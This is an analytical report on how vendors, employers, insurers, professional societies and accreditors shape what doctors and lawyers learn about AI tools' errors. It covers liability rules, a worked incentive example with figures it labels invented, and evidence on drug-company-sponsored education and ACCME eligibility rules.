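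API access also leaves it unclear whether researchers are testing the same product that doctors use. Every clinical tool that Wu and colleagues tested both ways scored lower when people typed the questions into the ordinary product than when the questions went through the API. The two rounds of testing were done at different times, so updates could explain the gap. If they don't, doctors may be using something slightly worse than the published scores suggest.

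Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would grant researchers access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal about giving them notes" on how to test properly. Some of those notes would be useful, as the dispute over memorised answers shows. But if a company can refuse access to researchers whose methods it dislikes, it has considerable influence over what the public learns about its product's errors.

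### When the law requires a vendor to explain limits

The clearest legal duties apply to medical devices. In the United States, the maker of a prescription device must generally give professionals the information they need to use it safely, including relevant hazards, side effects and precautions. EU law requires instructions for use to cover remaining risks and limitations. The instructions for AI that checks brain scans for strokes, for example, should explain which patients and scans it is meant for. But a hospital may file the instructions away without showing them to the doctors on duty.

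Many clinical chatbots fall outside these rules. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Lazarus reported that in January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration gave such tools more leeway. The exemption relies on doctors being able to check the tool, but it also frees the company from having to write device instructions that might help them do so.

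Regulators can use consumer protection law to challenge some misleading claims about AI products' accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. In September 2024 the company settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty.

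The settlement requires more teaching about errors than most of the professional rules described so far. If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients from inaccurate output. These disclosures must cover what training users need, which kinds of misuse make errors more likely, and how to monitor the output for patterns of inaccuracy.

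Those terms would make a good outline for any vendor's course, but they bind only Pieces, and only for five years. They also leave the company to describe its own product's limits, so hospitals depend on it to look for errors and report them honestly.

### What only the vendor knows

As with AI scribes, the vendor may be the only one who can tell a doctor which errors her tool makes most often. The vendor can collect users' complaints, corrections and low ratings, run unpublished tests, and see patterns that no single hospital would notice. OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day from US physicians, so even a rare error could appear in its records many times. Most customers never see such records, partly because they can contain patients' or clients' information, and partly because a frank list of failures would help competitors and people suing the company.

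The vendor also knows when the product has changed. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues could record only the date they tested it. Fox and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI scribes. OpenEvidence's terms allow it to change its content without notice. A vendor could spare teachers much retesting by announcing what it changed and which errors became more or less common.

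## What does each kind of teacher gain or lose by being frank?

A vendor that told customers which errors its product makes most often would prevent some harm but might lose sales. Whether candour is profitable depends largely on how much of the harm the vendor would otherwise have to pay for. Contracts, lawsuits and insurance policies show who pays. There is much less evidence of how liability for these costs affects what anyone teaches, so claims about motives are mostly inference.

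### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI scribe to clinics and is considering a short lesson showing that the scribe sometimes leaves allergies out of its notes. Using invented figures, suppose the lesson would deter 50 customers, each worth $500 in profit, so it would cost the company $25,000. It would also prevent $200,000 of harm.

If the company's contracts leave it paying for 10% of the harm, the lesson saves it $20,000, which is less than the $25,000 in lost sales. A company that considered only its profits would omit the lesson, even though the total harm is $200,000. It would teach the lesson if its share of the harm rose above 12.5%, which is $25,000 divided by $200,000.

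A 10% share is plausible. Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*. If one hospital that paid $20,000 a year suffered the whole $200,000 loss, such a cap would limit the vendor's share to 10%. The cap would not bind an injured patient, who never signed the contract and could try to sue the vendor directly.

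The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

| Situation | Lesson costs the vendor | Lesson saves the vendor | Does it teach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for 10% of the harm | $25,000 | $20,000 | No |
| The law raises its share to 15% | $25,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| 20 of the 50 customers test the scribe and would leave anyway | $15,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Bad publicity would cost it another $10,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

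Bad publicity only hurts a vendor if people connect the error with its product. Most of the court cases in Pfefferkorn's sample did not name the AI tool. If there were a 30% chance that a court would name the vendor's product, the expected loss from publicity would fall from $10,000 to $3,000, and the vendor would go back to omitting the lesson. Judges could therefore make candour more profitable by naming the tool in every order.

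Large buyers can test a product themselves or demand information before they sign. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides hosted by an insurance programme for nurses, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to take advantage of a buyer's market by bargaining for help with monitoring and for the vendor to cover some of their losses. She also suggests asking vendors what problems they would train users to look out for.

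Small customers have less leverage. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that customers can get higher liability caps by buying more expensive enterprise versions, which a lawyer practising alone is unlikely to do.

The example leaves out some things a real vendor would consider. The vendor may not know how much harm an error causes, and some customers might prefer a company that admits its product's faults.

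### Who pays for AI errors today

In American healthcare, hospitals and doctors pay most of the compensation for harm. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that providers are the liable party in most states, including when they use AI tools (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

A contract can help keep the vendor's share of the harm low. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the family of a patient who died in Alabama. The case involved software that screens for heart abnormalities, and the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

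Mello lists further obstacles for patients. A court may find that a developer owes them no duty when a clinician makes the final decision, or that software is not a "product" under product liability law. Proving that a defect caused a particular output is also hard when nobody can see how the model reached it. Judges have few precedents. Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare.

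Vendors' contracts also protect them in other industries. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack analysed a sample of contracts from TermScout, which rates contracts for fairness. She found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 38% capped the customer's. A warranty that the product would match its documentation appeared in 17% of the AI contracts, compared with 42% of contracts for other online software. A vendor that gives no such warranty risks less by leaving a known failure out of the manual.

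Legal liability may be shifting towards vendors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. A 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of negligence and practising medicine without authorisation, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. It alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed care for a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. The patient got the advice directly from the chatbot, so OpenAI cannot argue that a doctor made the final decision.

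At least one company, Doctronic, has obtained malpractice insurance to prepare for this kind of claim. It is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson said at a health conference that other technology companies may also come to accept some shared liability, especially for AI that acts with little supervision.

### Two proposals to change the sum

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. Bruce (2026) noted in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework also targets indemnification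 clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor.

These changes would give vendors and hospitals more reason to teach doctors about errors. They might also give doctors less reason to learn, depending on whether "as intended" includes checking the output.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, takes nearly the opposite approach. The bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make an AI developer immune from lawsuits over errors that occur when licensed professionals use its product for clients. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical details and give professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of the product's known limitations and failure modes. It could lose the immunity if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of releasing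 a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and someone suffered harm as a result. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

Suppose the invented scribe's missing allergies cause $500,000 of harm in total, of which the lesson would prevent $200,000. A silent vendor pays 10% of the total, or $50,000. A frank vendor loses $25,000 in sales but pays nothing for the harm, so the immunity makes candour profitable. However, the frank vendor isn't liable for the remaining $300,000 of harm, so it has less reason to fix the scribe.

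The bill, which Congress has not passed, calls for documentation rather than training, and a professional might never read the documentation. It also covers only limitations the developer knows about, which could reward developers for looking less hard for them. However, it requires a developer's technical documents to be at least as rigorous as those of its peers.

### Employers that have bought AI tools

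An employer that has paid for AI licences wants staff to use them, so it probably favours lessons on how to operate the tool. But it may also have to pay when an error does harm, so it generally has a stronger financial reason than the vendor to teach staff to catch errors.

Some hospitals bear the cost especially directly because they own their insurer. The University of Rochester shares one with Johns Hopkins, Yale and a group of New York institutions. According to URMC's *Malpractice Differential*, institutions and physicians with such insurance "ultimately pay their own losses". Physicians in the Rochester programme who completed risk education and another activity could pay 15% less in 2026 premiums than colleagues who did not take part. The programme covers safety in general and does not require a course on AI.

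Mello uses an invented case to show why a hospital's teaching matters. A nurse relies on an AI tool that warns of sepsis, but it sends no alert for a patient whose vital signs are already unusual because of illness and surgery, and he dies. Mello asks, among other things, what the hospital had told nurses about the tool's performance. If the hospital had told them nothing about such patients, it would be harder to argue that the nurse should have known to watch him more closely.

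Fear of lawsuits could make an employer's lessons either franker or vaguer. EisnerAmper, an accounting and advisory firm, examined a complaint over AI scribes and concluded that the plaintiffs' lawyers would probably seek the health system's training materials. A slide warning that the scribe omits allergies could show that the health system took care, or that it knew about a dangerous fault and kept using the product. A cautious lawyer might replace the warning with a general reminder to check the note.

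Some patients sue over consent rather than errors. In April 2026, several Californians sued two health systems over the AI scribe Abridge, alleging that staff recorded them without consent, according to Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026). A hospital responding to such cases may add an hour of training on consent and leave its teaching on errors unchanged.

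### Societies, course sellers and academics

A professional society with an AI sponsor risks losing money if its course embarrasses the sponsor. The teachers' union academy and the sports physicians' partnership with OpenEvidence both create this risk, though neither is evidence that a sponsor has changed a lesson. Societies also depend on their members, who face discipline and lawsuits when they miss AI errors. The AMA's campaign for vendors to disclose their products' limits serves those members well. A society that relied more on sponsorship and less on membership fees would probably be slower to start such a campaign.

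Companies that sell continuing education earn money when people enrol, and they do not pay for a client's losses when a former student misses a false quotation, so their share of the harm in the worked example is zero. They have little reason to hide AI errors, since an hour of stories about disgraced lawyers is cheap to produce and probably easy to sell. But they do have reason to avoid expensive teaching, such as having students search faulty drafts for errors and paying someone to mark the results. Busy professionals who only need the credit may also prefer the easier course. This is an inference from how the business works, and reputable providers may resist the pressure.

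Academics' incentives differ. One who consults for an AI company or owns its shares gains when the company prospers, and may lose access to its engineers and data after criticising it. One who is developing a rival tool can gain by making a company's product look unreliable. OpenEvidence alleged this conflict of interest at NYU. Charlotin's reference checker would presumably sell better if lawyers worried more about false citations.

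A course funded without vendors' money does not necessarily teach learners about AI's errors. The Mayo Clinic offers an AI course funded by a family foundation. According to the course description, leaders will share practical examples to "build confidence in applying AI", and the course will prepare learners to make informed decisions about using it. The course may cover failures, but the description does not emphasize them.

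### Malpractice insurers

Malpractice insurers have an unusually direct reason to teach professionals to catch AI errors, because they pay many of the resulting claims. Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that seven of 13 lawyers' insurers surveyed by the broker EPIC reported an increase in AI-related claims over the previous year. In earlier surveys, insurers were worried about AI but had not yet seen claims. Many insurers now ask law firms extra questions about AI risk, and EPIC's Eileen Garczynski said they want evidence that firms are taking meaningful steps to address it.

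Several insurers already teach courses on AI, and some give discounts for taking them. The table draws on ProAssurance's *System Update Required*, Copic's *AI* and Lawyers Mutual's *AI in Law Practice Today* (2026).

| Insurer | Course | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ProAssurance | Two hours for doctors on managing AI risk, with a pass mark of 75% | Up to 5% off the premium for those who qualify, and two education credits |
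| Copic | One hour for doctors, including how AI errors arise | One of the three points needed each year for a discount, and one education credit |
| Lawyers Mutual | About an hour for lawyers on AI trends and tools | Free to its policyholders, who save $75, and one technology credit |

These discounts reward general risk education rather than skill with AI. Copic offers more than 70 on-demand courses, so a doctor can earn the same discount without studying AI. ProAssurance has offered practices an additional discount when their administrators take an AI course, but that discount is expiring state by state during 2026.

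It is unclear how much the courses reduce claims. In *Reduce Medical Malpractice Losses with 24/7 Access to CME Articles*, the insurer MagMutual reported that, in a study of 35,796 healthcare providers, malpractice losses were 3.2% lower on average for each risk course taken. But the courses covered many subjects besides AI, and careful doctors may take more of them. MagMutual also uses the finding to promote its courses.

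An insurer's interests also differ from a patient's, because it pays for claims rather than for harm. Mello points out that few negligent injuries become claims. So insurers have less reason to teach doctors about errors that patients are unlikely to discover. They also benefit from lessons that make a doctor easier to defend in court. ProAssurance's objectives include disclosure, documentation and oversight by clinicians.

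Insurers may have a reason to exaggerate AI's limits, since they save nothing when a doctor finishes her notes an hour early. DHIA sells insurance to lawyers, and its *On-Demand Webinars* warns of "costly ethical and professional risks" and then invites visitors to request a quote. But Lawyers Mutual's course tells lawyers that the question is no longer whether to adopt AI but how. It covers specific tools and their daily use, and its description doesn't mention errors. Insurers may want to keep customers happy, or may believe that AI will prevent mistakes.

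Malpractice insurers also have to pay when doctors wrongly reject AI advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had correctly flagged the condition, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, more than when the AI had also missed it. A smaller share ruled against the radiologist when told the AI's error rate. Insurers that defend radiologists therefore have reason to teach doctors when to accept AI advice and to want vendors to publish error rates.

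### When insurers stop covering AI

Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI errors. In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI became available for businesses' general liability insurance. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer interviewed for the article had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them.

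Professional liability insurance, including malpractice cover, has changed less. The vast majority of law firms' policies have no explicit AI exclusion, according to a specialist quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. But some insurers now exclude or limit AI-related claims. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) adds that even without an exclusion, an insurer might argue that the policy does not apply because a lawyer who relied on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service".

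The concern includes large firms such as Sullivan & Cromwell, where a lawyer submitted a court filing with more than 40 hallucinations. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported that law firms could be the first professionals to face tighter policy wording.

If an insurer excluded AI errors from a law firm's policy, the firm would have a strong reason to train its staff, since it would have to pay for their AI errors itself. The insurer would have less reason to help, because those errors would no longer cost it anything.

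### Regulators and professions

A regulator does not sell AI tools, but it may face public blame when one harms somebody. People are much less likely to blame it when a doctor working without AI misses a diagnosis they would have made with it. This probably makes regulators more cautious, and some of the regional NHS bodies that told GPs not to use AI at all may have reasoned in the same way. Industry pushes for lighter regulation. AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, has urged the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Regulators do not always choose caution, and in January 2026 the agency gave some clinical AI tools more leeway.

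Professions have another reason to emphasise AI's limits, because AI might take over some of their work. The AMA has insisted on a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine, and California's new statute forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to AI. Both positions can protect the public, since a patient or client needs someone to be accountable. They also protect the incomes of doctors and lawyers, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters.

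Exaggerating AI's limits can also do harm. AI improved doctors' treatment plans in the study by Wu and colleagues, so a course that persuaded those doctors to avoid AI altogether would have prevented some errors but caused others.

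## Does sponsorship change what professionals learn and do?

No published study appears to have measured whether a vendor's money changes what an AI course teaches or what people do after taking it. AI researchers have studied related questions. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) compares several Google education partnerships with one another, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines citations in research papers. The closest evidence on teaching comes from doctors' courses, which drug companies have funded for decades, and from an economics course for American judges that businesses helped to fund.

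### Courses and trips from drug companies

In the 1980s, two rival drug companies each paid for a university course on calcium channel blockers, a group of blood pressure drugs. *The Impact of Drug Company Funding* (Bowman, 1986) compared what the speakers taught. Although the university had guidelines meant to keep sponsors from biasing the content, speakers in both courses were more likely to describe good effects for the sponsor's drug than for its competitors, and they usually favoured the sponsor's drug when they compared drugs directly.

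The sponsor's drug accounted for 60% of drug mentions in one course but only 31% in the other. Three such drugs were competing at the time, so 31% is about an even share, and someone who only counted mentions might have judged that course balanced.

In *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, Bowman and Pearle (1988) then surveyed 374 doctors who had attended one of these two courses or a third on beta blockers. The doctors reported their own prescribing just before the course and again six months later.

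Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, used pharmacy records to track a large hospital's use of two intravenous drugs. The company behind each drug had invited doctors from the hospital to a symposium at a holiday resort, with all expenses paid. Ten doctors attended each symposium. The tracking ran from 22 months before each trip to 17 months after it.

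The table shows what happened to the sponsors' drugs. Its figures for the courses come from *Using CME to build market share* (2008), a blog post critical of industry-funded education.

| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course funded by the maker of nifedipine | Its share of new prescriptions for calcium channel blockers | 47.9% | 53.5% |
| Course funded by the maker of diltiazem | Its share of new prescriptions for calcium channel blockers | 31.4% | 50.1% |
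| Trip funded by the maker of an antibiotic | Average units used by the hospital | 81 | 272 |
| Trip funded by the maker of a cardiovascular drug | Average units used by the hospital | 34 | 87 |

The two courses together are stronger evidence than either alone, because they covered the same subject and prescribing shifted toward each sponsor's drug after its own course. Bowman and Pearle considered the drugs broadly similar in benefits, side effects and cost, so it is hard to argue that the doctors had simply learned which was best.

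The study is also weak because the doctors reported their own prescribing, many didn't reply, and there was no comparison group of doctors who hadn't attended. The researchers could match each doctor's earlier and later answers only for the diltiazem course, where they matched 121 people.

Bowman and Pearle offered several explanations besides slanted talks. Sales representatives may have met the doctors at the course or visited them later, the course may have been part of a larger advertising campaign, or the doctors may have felt goodwill towards a company that had paid for something they enjoyed. Such goodwill could affect prescribing even if the teaching were balanced.

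Orlowski and Wateska studied a hospital's use of two drugs after doctors went on sponsored trips that combined lectures with a holiday. Use of the antibiotic more than tripled, and use of the cardiovascular drug rose about 2.6 times. National use at large hospitals did not follow the same pattern. But the researchers studied only one hospital, didn't account for other marketing, and couldn't separate the effect of the lectures from that of the holiday. Most of the doctors who went had believed that such a trip would not change what they prescribed.

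A smaller study is more relevant to teaching limits. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) includes it among the 58 studies reviewed. Of 75 hospital residents, 22 had heard a sponsored talk on Lyme disease by an academic who was also a drug company executive. The researchers asked all 75 how they would treat different cases. Those who had heard the talk were more likely to choose the sponsor's drug for a patient with a heart complication, which was the right choice. For mild disease, none of the residents who had heard the talk chose an appropriate oral antibiotic, compared with 21% of those who had not.

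The talk may therefore have taught residents when to use the product but not when not to use it. The study did little to prevent selection bias, so the two groups might have differed beforehand, and 22 people is a small number.

### What the reviews add

*Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Wazana, 2000) reviewed 29 studies and found that sponsored courses highlighted the sponsor's drugs more than other courses did. Doctors who attended sponsored courses or accepted travel money prescribed more of the sponsor's drugs. Only one person extracted the data, which is a weakness of the review.

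Later documents can make this evidence look more plentiful than it is. A German guideline, *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, reports that sponsored courses raise prescribing of the sponsor's products by 5.5% to 18.7%. Those numbers almost exactly match the percentage-point changes after the two calcium channel blocker courses, so the guideline is probably repeating Bowman and Pearle's results.

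*Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) is the most useful later review because it treats funded courses as a separate category. Of its 19 studies of practising physicians, 15 consistently linked contact with companies to more prescribing of promoted drugs, worse prescribing or higher costs. In the six studies that could be combined, doctors who had contact with companies had about 2.5 times the odds of prescribing in the industry's favour as doctors who did not, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 3.5.

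That figure mostly reflects sales visits, free samples and meals. Only two of the six studies involved courses or symposia, and the reviewers rated one of those, Bowman and Pearle's, at high risk of bias. They rated the evidence overall as moderate quality. None of the 19 studies measured whether patients fared worse.

*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) covered 36 studies of payments of every kind. Thirty found a positive link between payments and prescribing in all their analyses, and every study found a link in at least one. In 25 studies, larger or more frequent payments went with larger differences in prescribing. However, 21 studies had a serious risk of bias. Companies may also prefer to pay doctors who already like their drugs, which would produce much the same pattern.

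Evidence from places that limited marketing helps a little with that problem. *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions* (2017) reports, from an analysis of 16.1 million prescriptions, that physicians at academic medical centres prescribed modestly fewer promoted drugs and more of the alternatives after their centres restricted drug marketing. The restrictions covered marketing in general, so the study did not test the effect of courses specifically.

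### After the rules tightened

The courses and trips in the table all took place in the 1980s. American standards for commercial support of accredited medical courses date from 1992 and were updated in 2004. Drug companies can still pay for courses, but the standards forbid them to influence speakers or content, according to *Independence from industry cannot be compromised*, an article defending the system.

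Several studies since 2004 have found little commercial bias, mostly by asking the people who attended. Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues (2010), in *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education*, analysed evaluations of 213 courses that one university ran between 2005 and 2007. At the typical course, 97% of respondents said it was free of commercial bias, and courses with more industry funding were rated no more biased. The trade magazine MM+M reported that the Cleveland Clinic got similar answers about 197 industry-backed courses.

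The largest such study, *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, used evaluations from more than a million physicians who took online courses. Only 0.84% perceived bias in courses with commercial support, compared with 0.48% in courses without it.

These results show only that doctors rarely notice bias. Steinman and colleagues acknowledged that it could be too subtle for participants to detect. Audiences are also unlikely to notice an omission unless they already know the missing fact. *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says* (Krupa, 2011) describes a survey of 770 health professionals. Nearly 90% said that commercial support creates the potential for bias, although only 15% would abolish that support.

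Researchers who read the course material have been less reassured. One team examined online opioid courses that drug companies had funded and that complied with a federal drug-safety programme. The courses repeatedly blamed addiction and overdoses on misuse and street drugs rather than on prescribed opioids, contrary to medical knowledge and federal guidelines. The study suggests that a course can meet formal requirements and still mislead people about a product's dangers, though it doesn't show that anyone prescribed differently as a result.

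The ACCME also commissioned a literature review, which found "no evidence to support or refute" the claim that commercial support biases accredited courses, according to MM+M (2008). It later paid for an update, Cervero and Gaines's *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*. The ACCME has an interest in the answer because some of the providers it accredits accept industry money. The 2008 conclusion is fair if it means that nobody had properly tested courses under the newer standards, but there was already some evidence. Bowman's study is especially relevant because the university in it already had guidelines against bias.

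### The judges' seminars

A drug course can succeed by changing which brand a doctor chooses. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges offers evidence about whether courses can also influence how professionals reason. It ran a two-week economics course from 1976 to 1998, with substantial funding from pro-business foundations and corporations. Almost half of federal judges attended. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families.

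*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared changes in judges' decisions after the course with the decisions of colleagues who attended in other years. The course often had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. The study used about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentencing decisions.

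Appeals judges who had taken the course voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Opinions also contained more economics language, at least for the first few years.

The sentencing result is surprising because the course did not emphasise criminal law. The change was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes. According to a former director, Milton Friedman always began his course lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs.

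In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already shifting before they attended, so Ash and colleagues could not fully rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing. Their method also captures only short-term effects on judges who chose to attend.

The more serious limitation for the question of sponsorship is that every judge in the main comparison took the same privately funded course. An equally good publicly funded course might have changed their decisions just as much. Ash and colleagues themselves credit the change to the persuasive power of economics as a rigorous social science.

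The funders' influence is easier to see in who taught what. Liberal economists lectured alongside conservative ones, but George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the organiser, Henry Manne, confined the liberals to unthreatening topics such as supply and demand. Judges appointed by both parties nevertheless praised the course. Manne had raised money from 11 large corporations by stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, which limits monopolies. It is unclear whether the corporations got what they hoped for, because the study's main antitrust comparison had only about 100 cases and its results were too imprecise to establish an effect.

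### What carries over to AI

Like drug companies, AI companies that sponsor courses are paying to educate people who can affect their sales. The evidence on drug company sponsorship applies most directly to professionals who choose their own tools. A GP who chooses her own chatbot, as many do, is in much the same position as a doctor choosing between two similar blood pressure drugs. If a company paid for her course and the speakers praised its chatbot, the course could plausibly change her choice.

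Bias by omission carries over to AI courses as well. A course can say only true things, such as that people should check everything, and never mention that the sponsor's scribe tends to leave out allergies. Like the opioid courses, it would treat harm as the user's fault. Learners would probably not notice the omission, so even if teachers at the AFT's academy rated its sessions excellent, we would know little about whether Microsoft's or OpenAI's money had affected the content. Using several companies' tools gives some protection against favouritism, but the judges' course shows that a course can do this and still leave out awkward topics.

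An omission in a sponsored course doesn't prove that the sponsor caused it, since courses without vendor money can leave out the same material. To test for the sponsor's influence, researchers would need to compare sponsored and unsponsored courses on the same subject, as Bowman compared courses with rival sponsors.

One difference is that employers buy many AI tools, so a nurse who leaves a vendor's course enthusiastic usually can't switch her hospital to that vendor's product. She may still have some say. Brax and colleagues describe a 1994 study of physicians at a Cleveland hospital, 36 of whom had asked it to add particular drugs to its approved list. Physicians who had accepted a company's money to attend symposia had 7.9 times the odds of requesting that company's drugs. The estimate is very imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 55.6, but it suggests that sponsored education can influence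 an institution's purchasing through its staff.

Once the employer has bought the tool, the vendor gains more from heavy use and a renewed licence than from winning a comparison with a rival. Sponsorship might then affect how much people trust the tool. The drug studies provide little evidence on this, because they mostly counted prescriptions. The Lyme disease study is the nearest parallel, since it tested whether people knew when the sponsor's product was the wrong choice.

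AI errors can also be discovered much sooner than many of a drug's harms. A doctor can compare a scribe's note with the recording the same afternoon, whereas a rare side effect may emerge only after thousands of patients have taken a drug for years. Quick feedback could correct an overly optimistic course, and vendors have a reason to be honest about errors that customers will soon find anyway. These effects are much weaker for errors that nobody looks for, so a sponsored course might discuss invented court cases openly but neglect relevant authorities that the AI left out. This is a prediction from the vendor's incentives, and nobody has tested it.

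Drug companies have long argued that doctors need their expertise. *Framework for industry engagement and quality principles for industry-provided medical education* makes that case for Europe. The argument is stronger for AI, because vendors can change a product without notice and may hold the only records of its common mistakes. If vendors were kept out of teaching altogether, professionals could know less about the tools they use. But vendors' control of this information also makes bias harder to detect. Bowman and Pearle could judge that the competing drugs were similar, but an outsider reviewing an AI course may not know which faults the vendor knew about and left out.

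The analogy justifies treating a vendor-funded AI course as probably biased towards its sponsor, even if the people who took it noticed no bias, but it is too weak to predict how large the bias is. The best-known drug studies are old, and both the hospital study and the judges' study involved expenses-paid stays at resorts, while few AI webinars offer anything comparable. None of this research shows that people who take sponsored courses miss more errors.

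Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether sponsorship changes what professionals learn and do. In a pilot study, Infeld, Bell and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 38 people to read either an industry-funded or a non-industry publication on opioids, and asked some of them to assess its key messages. A similar trial could assign professionals to vendor-funded or independent AI courses and then give everyone the same faulty draft to correct.

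## Do the rules on commercial influence in continuing education cover AI companies?

ACCME's rules stop drug companies from controlling the accredited courses that American doctors take, but they cover only some AI companies. ACCME sorts companies by their main business, and its list of acceptable organisations includes software developers. So an employee of a company that sells AI scribes could probably teach an accredited course about its scribe, and ACCME's disclosure rules would not cover her financial interest in it.

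### How ACCME's test works

Under ACCME's *Eligibility* rule, a company is ineligible if its primary business is making, marketing, selling or distributing healthcare products used by or on patients. Examples include drug companies, device manufacturers, makers of health-related wearables, and advertising firms whose clients are ineligible. Eligible organisations include hospitals, medical schools, insurers, publishers, electronic health records companies and "software or game developers". Other organisations can also qualify if nothing makes them ineligible, so a new kind of business is eligible by default.

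An ineligible company cannot award credit or provide a course jointly with an organisation that can. Its owners and employees generally cannot plan a course, teach it or influence its content. The company can help pay for a course as long as the accredited provider keeps control. Its consultants can teach once the provider has taken steps to prevent bias and told learners about the relationship.

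ACCME's *Standard 3* makes three exceptions for employees. They can teach subjects unrelated to their company's products, present basic science without recommending any care, or act as technicians who demonstrate how to use a medical device safely. In ACCME's *Case Scenarios* (2025), an employee of a vaccine company can lecture on supply chains, but the owner of a company that makes a robotic knife for keyhole surgery can't lecture on keyhole surgery in children, because she would have a chance to favour the knife.

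Most of these rules don't apply to eligible companies. Teachers must report even small financial ties from the past 24 months, but only ties to ineligible companies. *Standard 4* (2026) defines commercial support as money or in-kind help from ineligible companies, so a grant from an eligible AI company doesn't count. The Massachusetts Medical Society disclosed its lecturer's ties to Google, but ACCME may not have required it to, since healthcare products are not Google's primary business.

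Eligible companies must follow *Standard 2* (2026), which bans marketing and sales from all accredited education. Teachers may not actively promote products that serve their own financial interests. An employee of a company that sells AI scribes could not use a course to recruit customers. The ban is harder to apply to an employee who fails to mention that the scribe leaves out allergies. ACCME expects teaching to be accurate and balanced, but a reviewer who didn't know about the fault would have no reason to think the lesson unbalanced.

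### Four companies

The table applies the test to four kinds of company. The last two rows are interpretations, because ACCME does not appear to have published a ruling on either.

| Company | Status | Can its employees teach doctors about its product for credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Ineligible | Generally not |
| Maker of a cleared AI device that reads scans | Ineligible | Mainly how to use it safely |
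| Records company that also sells AI | Probably eligible | Probably |
| AI search service funded by drug advertising | Unclear | Only if the company is eligible |

The drug company is the easiest case, but one of its data scientists could probably still teach a general class on how language models fail, as long as the class was unrelated to the company's products.

A company that sells AI for spotting strokes on brain scans is a device manufacturer, so it is ineligible too. Its employees can show radiologists how to use the software safely, but cannot advise them on whether or when to use it. This makes sense for a surgical tool but is awkward for AI, because much of what a doctor needs to learn is when not to rely on it. An employee who warned radiologists not to use the software on patients with previous brain surgery might be breaking the rule.

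In one of ACCME's examples, an ultrasound company's employees help learners handle the probe, while a consultant to the company, who also sits on its board, explains when doctors should and shouldn't use the device. ACCME accepts the consultant's teaching role because he is neither an owner nor an employee, so the education provider can manage and disclose the relationship.

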